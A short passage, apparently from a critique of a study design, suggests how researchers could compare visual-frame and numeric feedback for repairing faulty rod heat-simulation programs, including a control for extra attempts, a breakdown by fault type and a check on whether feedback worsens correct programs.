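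The fourth group would show how much of the improvement comes from extra attempts. Sorting the results by type of fault would also help, since an average could hide opposite effects. For example, frames might help more when a heater is at the wrong end of the rod, and numbers might help more when the conductivity is wrong. The researchers should also include some correct programs in the starting set and count how often each kind of feedback makes them worse.
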